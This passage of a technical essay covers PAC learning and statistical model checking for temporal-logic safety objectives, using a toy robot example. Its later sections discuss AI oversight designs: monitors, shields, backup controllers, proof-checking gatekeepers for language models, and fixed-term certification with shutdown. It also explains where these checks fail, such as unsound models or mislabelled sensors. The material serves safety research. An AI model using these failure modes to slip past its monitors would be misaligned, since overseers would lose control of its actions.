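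The owner can't check the second condition from the data. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the condition concerns models that the data don't distinguish, so the same data are consistent with the condition holding or failing. The paper's method decides whether it holds from a given list of candidate models. This replaces an assumption about μ with the assumption that the list contains the true model. Similarly, a designer can derive p_min from a simulator's code but not from its output.

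For episodes of fixed length, *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) makes the condition easier to meet by comparing sets of continuations instead of single ones. In the T-maze, one such set contains every episode in which the robot gets a reward for turning left. Each of these episodes is very unlikely, but together they are common if episodes are long enough, since random moves reach the end of a ten-move corridor after 220 steps on average. The paper's algorithm can need exponentially fewer samples when a simple pattern like this one separates the memory states.

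### The same machine with and without a horizon

Memory increases the number of samples needed for learning, but F dock is unlearnable because it has no deadline or discount. Consider a machine with two states that gives a reward of 1 when the robot first docks and nothing afterwards. If each episode lasts 100 steps, or if the rewards are discounted by 0.99, the task is PAC-learnable on every floor. If the designer removes the deadline and the discount, a policy's expected total reward is its probability of satisfying F dock, and the two-door floors rule out any sample bound. The machine, the product and the number of unknown distributions are the same in all three cases, so memory doesn't explain the difference.

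A task can be unlearnable even if it requires no memory. Maximizing the long-run average reward for steps at the dock has the same problem, though it needs only a machine with one state. The average-reward bounds of Bourel and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot can always get back, and by including D. Suppose the robot can return to the hall from behind either door, but each push opens a door only with probability p. D is then at least 1/p, and the bound exceeds T, the largest possible regret, whenever p is below about 1/√T. After a million steps, the bound is therefore uninformative if the doors open less than once in a thousand pushes on average.

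## Checking a fixed policy by sampling

The bounds so far are on the number of samples a learner needs to find a good policy. Checking how likely a given policy is to satisfy the formula is easier, because fixing the policy leaves no actions to compare and turns the environment into a Markov chain. *Statistical model checking* does this by running the policy many times and counting how often the formula holds. Younes and Simmons proposed this approach in 2002 in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Their method combines simulation with hypothesis testing, and the user chooses the error probabilities in advance.

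### Tasks with a deadline

Suppose the task is "reach the dock within 100 moves". Each run of 100 moves either succeeds or fails, and if every run starts afresh from s₀, the runs are independent. So n runs amount to n tosses of a coin with an unknown probability p of success. Let p̂ be the fraction of runs that succeed. By a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, p̂ is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The same holds for being too low, so the total probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

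n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 runs. It does not include the number of states or any transition probability. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on the number of people polled, not the size of the country.

Checking also takes far fewer samples than learning. For "stay off the stairs for 100 steps" with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 738 runs are enough, or 73,800 transitions. Of the learning methods, direct estimation with a generative model had the lowest bound for that task on the toy floor, at about 7 × 10⁷ samples even without constants and logarithms.

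A check estimates V(π) but not V*. If the robot succeeds in 70% of its runs, the owner can't tell whether a better policy exists. However, V* is at most 1, so a policy with a value of at least 0.95 is within 0.05 of the optimum in any environment. So if a good policy almost always succeeds at a task, a check can replace the learner's guarantee, however the robot found its policy.

### Tighter intervals

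Okamoto's bound is simple but requires more runs than necessary. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* needs fewer because it uses the exact probabilities of the binomial distribution. It excludes a value of p if that value gives a probability below δ/2 to success counts at least as high as the observed one, or to counts at least as low. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that 9,701 runs are then enough for the same ε and δ, even in the worst case, where half the runs succeed. If all 9,701 succeed, the interval extends from 0.9996 to 1.

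The interval in most statistics textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), can fail badly for rare events. Suppose the robot falls once in 1,000 episodes on average and the owner tests it for 500. There is a 61% chance of seeing no fall, and the interval for the risk is then the single point 0. As a result, the interval contains the true risk only about 39% of the time instead of 95%. Budde and colleagues measured the same 39% in a simulated example with a rare large reward. They also surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that, of the ten that accept a target precision for a probability, only two used a method with a valid guarantee, both times Okamoto's bound.

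Algorithms that estimate every transition of an MDP can also use exact intervals, but this reduces the number of samples by less. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found that replacing Hoeffding's inequality with exact intervals reduced the number by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. The factor is below the 1.9 for a single policy because the algorithm has to divide δ among many transitions, and the advantage of exact intervals shrinks as δ gets smaller. Ignoring transitions that can't affect the result, such as those inside an end component, gave much larger reductions. With all improvements together, nine benchmark tasks needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. In the most extreme, 455 samples gave at least the precision that had previously taken 61,140.

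### Yes-or-no questions

Often an owner only needs to know whether p is above a threshold, such as 0.9. The *sequential probability ratio test* decides this, stopping as soon as the data allow. The owner chooses an *indifference region* around the threshold, say from 0.89 to 0.91, in which either answer is acceptable. After each run, the test divides the probability of the results so far if p were 0.91 by their probability if p were 0.89. A success multiplies this ratio by 0.91/0.89, and a failure by 0.09/0.11. With an error probability of 5% in each direction, the owner concludes that p is above the threshold when the ratio reaches 19, and below it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

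If every run succeeds, the test stops after 133 runs. If p is 0.97, it takes about 190 runs on average. The average is highest when p is close to 0.9, at about 1,900 runs, which is still far fewer than the 9,701 needed for an interval of ±0.01. But the owner learns only which side of the threshold p is on.

The ratio test accounts for checking the data after every run, but ordinary confidence intervals don't. An owner who recomputes a 95% interval after every run, and stops when it looks narrow enough, no longer has 95% confidence, because the stopping time depends on the data. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that an owner who keeps recomputing a standard interval will, with probability 1, eventually get one that excludes the true value of p, unless p is 0 or 1.

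One remedy is to test in two batches. The owner allocates part of δ to a small first batch, which gives a rough interval for p, and uses that interval to calculate the size of the second. If the first batch uses 0.01 of a total δ of 0.05 and shows that p is at least 0.95, a second batch of roughly 2,100 runs is enough for ε = 0.01. Another remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, so the owner can stop at any time. In the long run, the width of these intervals shrinks like √(log log n / n) instead of √(1/n), so they are only slightly wider.

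Kueffner and colleagues used confidence sequences to find the best reachability probability in MDPs with a known graph. On their benchmarks, a corrected version of the algorithm by Ashok's group needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, and about 38 times as many as the single method that Kueffner and colleagues recommend. They also argue that several published algorithms reuse the same confidence each time they check the samples, which invalidates the proofs. They include ω-PAC, by Perez and colleagues, but the objection doesn't seem to apply to it, because ω-PAC estimates each state-action pair only once, after exactly k samples.

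An owner who has only old logs can't generate more runs. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* explains that a fixed set of runs still supports conclusions, but the owner can't choose the error probability in advance.

### When the task has no deadline

Without a deadline, the impossibility applies again, even to checking a single policy. Suppose the policy keeps the robot in the hall forever and the formula is G ¬stairs. The formula holds with probability 1 on a floor where the hall is safe, but with probability 0 on a floor where each step carries a risk d of a fall.

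Until the robot falls, the two floors look the same, so the argument from the two-door floors applies again. To estimate the probability to within an ε below ½ with δ = 0.05, a check needs at least about 2.9/d steps (2.9 million if d is one in a million), so no fixed number of steps works for every d.

Runs of H steps can still bound some probabilities from one side. A run that docks within H steps satisfies F dock whatever happens later, so the probability of docking within H steps is a lower bound on the probability of F dock. Similarly, the probability of avoiding the stairs for H steps is an upper bound on the probability of G ¬stairs. The owner can estimate both bounds with the formula for n above. For safety formulas like G ¬stairs, though, an upper bound can't reassure the owner, because it only shows how good the policy could be. For G F dock, runs of H steps give neither bound, because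 no finite run can confirm or refute it.

Early methods for tasks without a deadline tried to avoid the problem by ending each run at random. Daca and colleagues describe one that stops with a small probability at every step and then corrects for the early stopping. Its guarantee holds only in the limit and depends on an eigenvalue of the Markov chain that is as hard to compute as the answer.

### Recognising an inescapable set

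Daca and colleagues instead use p_min to decide when a run has entered a set of states that it can't leave. Their algorithm builds a graph of the transitions that the run has taken. A set of states in this graph is a *candidate* if every state in it can reach every other and the run has not left the set since entering it.

If a candidate has an exit, a run that visits each of its states k times misses that exit with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k. A learner that looks for unseen transitions uses the same evidence to conclude that a candidate has no exit.

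A run may pass through many false candidates before it settles, and each is a chance to make a mistake. The algorithm therefore demands more evidence each time. For the i-th candidate, it requires

k = (i + log₂(1/δ)) / log₂(1/(1 − p_min))

visits to each state. This limits the error for that candidate to δ/2ⁱ, and the errors for all candidates add up to at most δ. With δ = 0.001 and p_min = 0.01, the first candidate needs 757 visits to each state, and every later one needs 69 more than the one before.

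For example, a robot on the toy floor, where p_min is 0.1, might always use the short route. The task is G F dock, so the algorithm works on the product with the automaton. The first candidate is the loop between hall and dock, which the algorithm would accept after 73 visits to each of its states. But the robot has only about a 0.05% chance of surviving 73 trips. If it falls on the tenth, the second candidate is the bottom of the stairs. After about 79 steps there, the algorithm accepts this candidate as a place the robot will never leave and counts the run as a failure.

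For reachability, the algorithm can mistake a successful run for a failure but not the reverse, because a run that has reached the target certainly counts as a success. For general LTL formulas, it can make both errors. In either case, the probability that the algorithm counts a run as a success is within δ of the true satisfaction probability, so the owner can apply the sequential test with a slightly narrower indifference region.

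In experiments with the error probabilities and the indifference region both set to 0.01, the algorithm took 31 seconds on a model with about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ states, while exact computation timed out. On an artificial 39-state chain, from a family built so that runs meet many false candidates, the algorithm timed out and exact computation took two seconds. The algorithm's running time therefore depends less on the number of states than on how quickly runs settle and the size of the sets they settle in.

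If the declared p_min is too high, the check can certify an unsafe policy for G F dock, just as a learner can.

### Using a known settling time

A check is even simpler if the owner knows the policy's ε-recurrence time T. Perez and colleagues describe an estimator that needs no other information about the chain:

1. Run the policy ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) times for T steps each.
2. For each run, draw the graph of its transitions and find the set of states in which it ended up.
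3. Count the run as a success if that set is accepting, and return the fraction of successes.

With probability at least 1 − ε, a run has settled by step T, so cutting runs short changes the expected fraction by at most ε. Sampling adds another error of at most ε, so the estimate is within 2ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a total error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 73,778 runs. (As for ω-PAC, the proof needs the stricter definition of settling.)

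Checking a fixed policy requires a T that holds for that policy, not one that covers every positional policy, as learning does. On the toy floor, a robot that always takes the long route settles within 13 steps with probability above 0.995, so T = 13 is enough for ε = 0.005. Rare falls on the short route can make the learner's T enormous, but they don't affect this value. As in learning, we can't confirm T from the runs.

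### What a clean record shows

Suppose the owner tests the robot for 3,000 independent episodes of 100 steps each and it never falls. If the risk of a fall is r per episode, a clean record has probability (1 − r)^3000. This is below 5% for every r above

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

The owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 0.1% per episode. For any n episodes without a fall, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3/n. (A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval gives 0.12% for the 3,000 episodes, because it uses half of δ for the lower limit.) If the robot had fallen once in the 3,000 episodes, the limit would be about 0.16%.

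A risk of 0.1% per episode adds up over a long deployment. The table shows the chance of at least one fall if the risk is exactly at the limit.

| Further episodes | Chance of at least one fall |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

So the record is consistent with a near-certain fall somewhere in the next 10,000 episodes, but also with no risk at all. To calculate the probability of a fall, the owner would need a prior belief about the risk. If all values of the per-episode risk r were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a fall in the next 10,000 episodes would be 10,000/13,001, or 77%. But Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid such calculations because nothing justifies a particular prior for an unknown system. Without a prior, the owner would need about 584,000 episodes without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the risk over 10,000 episodes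 is at most 5%.

The limit also applies only to episodes of the tested length. If the robot's steering becomes unreliable when its battery runs low after 500 steps, no number of 100-step episodes will reveal the problem.

### What makes a check invalid

The calculation assumes that future episodes come from the same Markov chain as the tests. A small change to the floor can matter more than the sampling error. If the probability of any set of next states changes by up to η at each step, the risk over 100 steps can rise by up to 100η. With η = 0.0001, that is one percentage point, ten times the limit from the clean record. If the robot will work in many buildings, 3,000 episodes in one of them sample only one building. If the robot keeps learning after the test, the result applies to a policy it no longer uses.

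Another common mistake is to choose a policy and test it on the same runs. Suppose the owner has 100 candidate policies, each with a true risk of just over 0.1%, and tests each for 3,000 episodes. Each policy has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one will is over 99%. The owner is therefore almost certain to find a policy that seems to justify 95% confidence in a risk below 0.1%, though none of them has a risk that low. Reusing training runs as the test causes the same problem, because the learner selected its policy for doing well in those runs.

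The owner can avoid this problem by choosing a policy on any evidence and then testing only that policy on 3,000 new episodes. If new runs are impractical, the owner can instead divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each test then needs 99.95% confidence, and 3,000 clean episodes limit the risk to 0.25% instead of 0.1%. Limiting it to 0.1% takes about 7,600 clean episodes.

Repeating a test until it succeeds is just as misleading. Suppose a robot's true risk of falling is 0.2% per episode, and its owner restarts the count after every fall and stops at 3,000 clean episodes in a row. The robot has only a 0.25% chance of passing on the first attempt, but it is certain to pass eventually, after an average of about 200,000 episodes and 400 falls. Reporting only the last 3,000 episodes would hide those falls.

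## Whether the limits count against temporal logic for safe objectives

Even an owner who tests honestly learns about only a limited number of episodes, while most safety requirements have no end date. This mismatch suggests an argument against temporal logic as a language for safe objectives:

1. Designers state safety requirements with "always" or "never", as in G ¬stairs.
2. No algorithm can PAC-learn such a formula in an unknown environment.
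3. An objective is unfit for safety-critical use if nobody can certify how well a learner pursues it.
4. Temporal logic is therefore unfit for stating safe objectives.

Yang and colleagues prove the second premise and come close to stating the third. They call the consequence of their theorem "unacceptable" for applications that need strong guarantees, such as traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles. But neither they nor Littman and colleagues, who designed GLTL, conclude that designers should give up temporal logic. One reason to keep the formula, according to Alur and colleagues, is that anyone can use it to check independently whether the finished policy does what the designer asked.

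### How long is "always"?

Because robots wear out, an owner can replace G ¬stairs with "stay off the stairs for H steps", where H is the robot's service life in steps. This objective is finitary and therefore PAC-learnable, but the number of samples needed to learn it depends on H.

The two floors from the safety proof of Alur's group give a lower bound. On one floor the hall carries a risk d of a fall at each step and the storeroom is safe, and on the other floor it is the reverse. The robot can divide its life between the rooms or toss a coin to choose one, but its values on the two floors never add up to more than 1 + (1 − d)^H. If (1 − d)^H is just below 1 − 2ε, no policy is ε-optimal on both floors. The argument from the two-door floors then applies, and the learner needs at least

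H × ln(1/(2δ)) / ln(1/(1 − 2ε))

samples. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 22H. The table compares it with the number that is enough for direct estimation with a generative model, again without constants and logarithms.

| Service life, at one step per second | Steps H | At least | Enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 seconds | 100 | 2,200 | 7 × 10⁷ |
| One day | 86,400 | 1.9 million | 5 × 10¹³ |
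| One year | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 690 million | 7 × 10¹⁸ |

The true requirement is probably much closer to the lower figure, because the bound for direct estimation assumes the largest possible error at every step. Even so, the learner needs 22 service lives of experience before the robot enters service. A fleet or a fast simulator could supply that. With a stricter tolerance of ε = 0.001, the minimum rises to about 1,150 service lives.

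A small ε also doesn't make the robot safe. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best one, so if the best policy avoids the stairs with probability 0.6, a policy that avoids them with probability 0.55 satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.05.

The owner could certify the robot for a short term and then renew. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes a similar proposal from a position paper she wrote with David Dalrymple and others. An AI system would run for a fixed term, then shut down or enter a safe mode unless a new verification succeeded. Under the two lower bounds above, this doesn't reduce the experience needed before the first term. If the owner divides the service life into ten terms, the shortfalls add up, so each term is allowed only a tenth of ε. The stricter tolerance cancels the effect of the shorter horizon, and the minimum is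 still about 22 service lives. The advantage of renewal is that each term supplies data the owner can use to decide whether to renew or stop.

A bounded formula also places no constraint on what happens after its last step, H. A robot rolling towards the stairs at step H has still satisfied the formula. The owner can fix this by requiring the robot to be parked at the dock at step H, and the formula is still finitary.

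So the first premise is true of how people write requirements, but a system with a known service life rarely needs the infinite version. The second premise then does not apply, although learning can still require many samples if the service life is long.

### The logic or the unknown environment?

The second premise depends on an unknown environment and an undiscounted, infinite horizon. Replacing the formula with a reward doesn't by itself remove either condition. The same limit applies to long-run average reward. It also applies to an undiscounted penalty of 1 for the first fall, because the expected penalty is the probability of ever falling.

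Switching to rewards therefore makes the task learnable only if the designer adds a discount or a deadline, and the designer could have added either to the formula. The notation of plain LTL does count against it, because the shortest way to write a safety requirement produces an unlearnable objective. "Always" takes one symbol, while its bounded version takes one term per step.

Researchers also dispute whether the PAC standard is the right one. Perez and colleagues suggest that the number of state-action pairs doesn't fully capture how complex an environment is. Alur and colleagues call for better theoretical measures, because existing algorithms do well in practice. Both points are good reasons to expect learning to succeed in ordinary environments, but they are weaker reasons to trust a safety-critical system, whose owner worries most about unusual ones.

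### Uses that need no learning guarantee

A designer can use a formula as a target for training, to test a finished policy, to monitor the robot while it runs, and to restrict what the robot may do. The third premise covers only the first of these uses.

A *monitor* runs the formula's automaton alongside the robot and raises an alarm as soon as the labels so far form a bad prefix. It needs no model and no training. Every violation of a safety formula has a bad prefix, so with correct labels the monitor catches every fall. "Always" is therefore well suited to monitoring, even though no algorithm can PAC-learn it. "Eventually" is less suitable, because a monitor can confirm that the robot has reached the dock but can never confirm that it won't reach it, and for G F dock the monitor can never give a verdict either way.

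An alarm that sounds after the robot has fallen down the stairs is too late. The owner can instead monitor a stricter formula, such as G ¬near_stairs, and stop the robot when it gets near the stairs.

A monitor can also check the model that a guarantee relies on. Ammann describes one that compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and switches to a trusted backup system when they disagree. This protects the robot only if the model's errors first show up in harmless ways. If the model omits the possibility of a fall on the short route, the monitor may not detect the error until the robot has fallen down the stairs.

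A *shield* acts earlier, by using a model to block actions that could lead to a violation. For G ¬stairs it works as follows:

1. Start with all states that are not on the stairs.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops changing.
4. During operation, block every action that might lead outside the set.

On the toy floor, the set is the hall and the dock, and the shield blocks the short route. If the model is right, the robot satisfies G ¬stairs with probability 1, whichever of the remaining actions it takes. It can then use discounted rewards to learn to be fast, and the owner needs no PAC guarantee for the formula.

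The shield doesn't use transition probabilities, only a list of possible transitions. Including a transition that never happens can only make the shield block more actions, but omitting one that does happen can make it allow a dangerous action. The designer therefore needs a complete list, which is easier to provide than an exact one. If the list is too cautious, however, the shield becomes useless. For example, if the list allows any move to end on the stairs, the shield blocks every action. The designer then has to estimate probabilities and limit the total risk over a service life.

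Ammann describes a related design called *black-box simplex*, which has an advanced controller and a more conservative baseline controller. The system looks a short way ahead, at least two steps, to check that the baseline could still bring it back to safety, and switches to the baseline before that stops being true. For example, a robot moving fast toward stairs might have a baseline controller that brakes. If one more step at full speed would make it too late to stop, the baseline takes over and brakes now.

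These short checks can establish an unbounded "always" because the robot starts in a state from which it can recover, and every move either keeps it in such a state or gives control to the baseline in time. Samples alone can't support this conclusion, because it depends on a model of braking distance that is valid at every step. If each check has probability d of being wrong, the risk over H steps can be as high as Hd, so the guarantee again covers only a limited service life.

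The third premise is therefore false as stated. With a shield or a backup controller, the owner can certify that the system obeys the formula without certifying the learner, though the certificate is only as reliable as the model used to build the shield or controller.

### Harm during learning

A PAC guarantee covers only the policy that the learner returns, so it doesn't limit what happens during training. Perez and colleagues give an example in which the learner should remain in its initial state s₀ forever, an objective written as G s₀. One action always keeps the learner in s₀, while the other makes it leave with probability p. To tell the two actions apart, the learner has to observe itself leaving s₀, which the objective forbids.

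Observing the slip isn't strictly necessary if the learner has a lower bound on p. It might happen to try only the safe action, and recognise it as safe after enough uneventful steps. But no learner can count on such luck on every floor. Consider again the two floors where either the hall or the storeroom is risky, and suppose a learner has a PAC guarantee with ε below ½ on both. The probabilities that it falls during training on each floor then add up to at least 1 − 2δ. The proof compares both floors with a third on which neither room has any risk:

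1. A training record without a fall is at most as likely on a risky floor as on the riskless one.
2. Each policy that the learner returns is good for at most one of the risky floors. The probabilities of training without a fall and returning a good policy therefore add up to at most 1 over the two floors.
3. The learner returns a bad policy with probability at most δ on each floor.
4. The probabilities of training without a fall therefore add up to at most 1 + 2δ.

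On at least one of the floors, then, the robot falls during training with probability at least ½ − δ, or 45% for δ = 0.05. This is true however the learner explores and however small the risk per step is. A stricter guarantee, meaning a smaller δ, raises this minimum.

Practical algorithms can cause far more falls than this minimum. Suppose ω-PAC runs on a two-door floor where doors open with probability 0.01, with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and the correct T of 300. The algorithm treats a door as known only after about 775 million pushes. If it starts with the wrong door and keeps pushing it, the robot falls down the stairs about 7.7 million times before that door counts as known.

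Learning which actions are dangerous by trying them is harmful whatever language specifies the objective. The same proof applies to a bounded formula, which replaces "always" with a service life, whenever the risky room is dangerous enough that no policy is ε-optimal on both floors. It also applies to rewards if the penalty for falling is large enough.

In a simulator, falls do no damage, but the robot learns only about the dangers the simulator includes. A shield can prevent falls in the real environment from the first step. But the robot never tries the actions the shield blocks, so it can't discover that one of them is harmless. If the shield's model wrongly predicts a fall on the short route, the robot will always take the long one.

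### What remains of the objection

Every method that restores a guarantee for "always" relies on an assumption that data can't confirm, such as a lower bound on p_min, a settling time or a shield's list of transitions. In reply to a similar objection, Ammann argues that any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that her approach at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can inspect a written assumption and choose a more cautious one, although inspection will miss errors that no one thinks to look for.

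The alternatives that avoid such assumptions change the task. Perez and colleagues object that discounted versions of LTL have "significantly different semantics" from the original. A service life also changes the task, since nothing after the last day counts, but that is easier to explain to the people who will live with the robot than what a discount factor of 0.99 allows.

The theorems also assume that the environment has finitely many states. The negative results still apply to robots with continuous positions and speeds, because finite environments are a special case of continuous ones. The positive results don't automatically apply, because a designer who divides the floor into cells to get finitely many states may assign the same state to a robot that can still brake and one that can't.

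Labels are a further weakness, because the theory assumes that the labelling function's output is correct. Suppose a stairs detector gives a false alarm once in a million steps on average, wherever the robot is. At one step per second, a robot that never goes near the stairs sets off about 32 false alarms a year. Over an infinite run, a false alarm is certain, so G ¬stairs has probability 0 under every policy and the learner cannot use it to choose between them.

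Missed detections are more dangerous. If the camera can't detect an unlit staircase, a policy that sends the robot down it every night satisfies the formula with probability 1. More samples make the owner more confident in the wrong result, because every sample has the same wrong label. A shield, a monitor and a statistical check would all miss the error if they used the same camera.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

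*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals for making advanced AI systems safe using formal models. According to Ammann's summary, each proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier checks that the AI system's output meets the specification in the model before the output can affect the world. Ammann contrasts this with the current practice of testing systems and patching failures, which can't cover every input or future environment.

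The impossibility theorem shows that, without assumptions about the environment, no fixed amount of testing can certify an unbounded "always". This supports part of the case, but the theorem gives no reason to think that someone can supply a good enough world model, which the case also requires.

Ammann answers that the model has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it predicts is true, but it doesn't have to be precise. A sound model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, without giving its value. A shield's list of transitions needs to be sound in the same way. One of Ammann's examples shows how hard soundness is to obtain. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that was fitted to data and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes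 that it had no certified error bound. She suggests using a monitor to detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one, and then switching to a backup controller.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* prompted part of the essay, replies in its comments. He complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that verification is feasible, but the need for guarantees for current AI when arguing that it is important. He calls it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and asks for a demonstration instead of more papers. Another commenter answers that the position paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way.

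Hatfield-Dodds also supports monitoring, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but not of the method, because the guarantee holds only if the model is correct. No data can confirm the model in advance, so an owner with a proof still has good reason to watch for evidence against the model.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, defends a version in which a "gatekeeper" stands between the AI system and the world. A language model may compute its answer in any way, but it must produce a proof that the answer meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences from a list that a safety board had approved. In temporal logic, this is the safety formula G ¬unlisted. The machine can evaluate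 the label *unlisted* exactly by comparing a sequence with the list, and the gatekeeper needs no samples to enforce the formula, although the list may still contain a dangerous sequence.

Omohundro expects AI to make theorem proving and verified software widely available. Better provers would make it easier to derive conclusions from a model, but a proof can't show that the model leaves out a possible transition.

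Ammann considers the approach promising for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. For a language model that acts on a computer, whether the approach works depends on the labels in the requirement. A monitor can check "Never delete a backup before its replacement has passed a check" from the computer's logs, and a gatekeeper can enforce it by refusing the command. "Never mislead the user" has the same logical form, G ¬misled, but whether it holds depends on what the user comes to believe, which the logs don't record.
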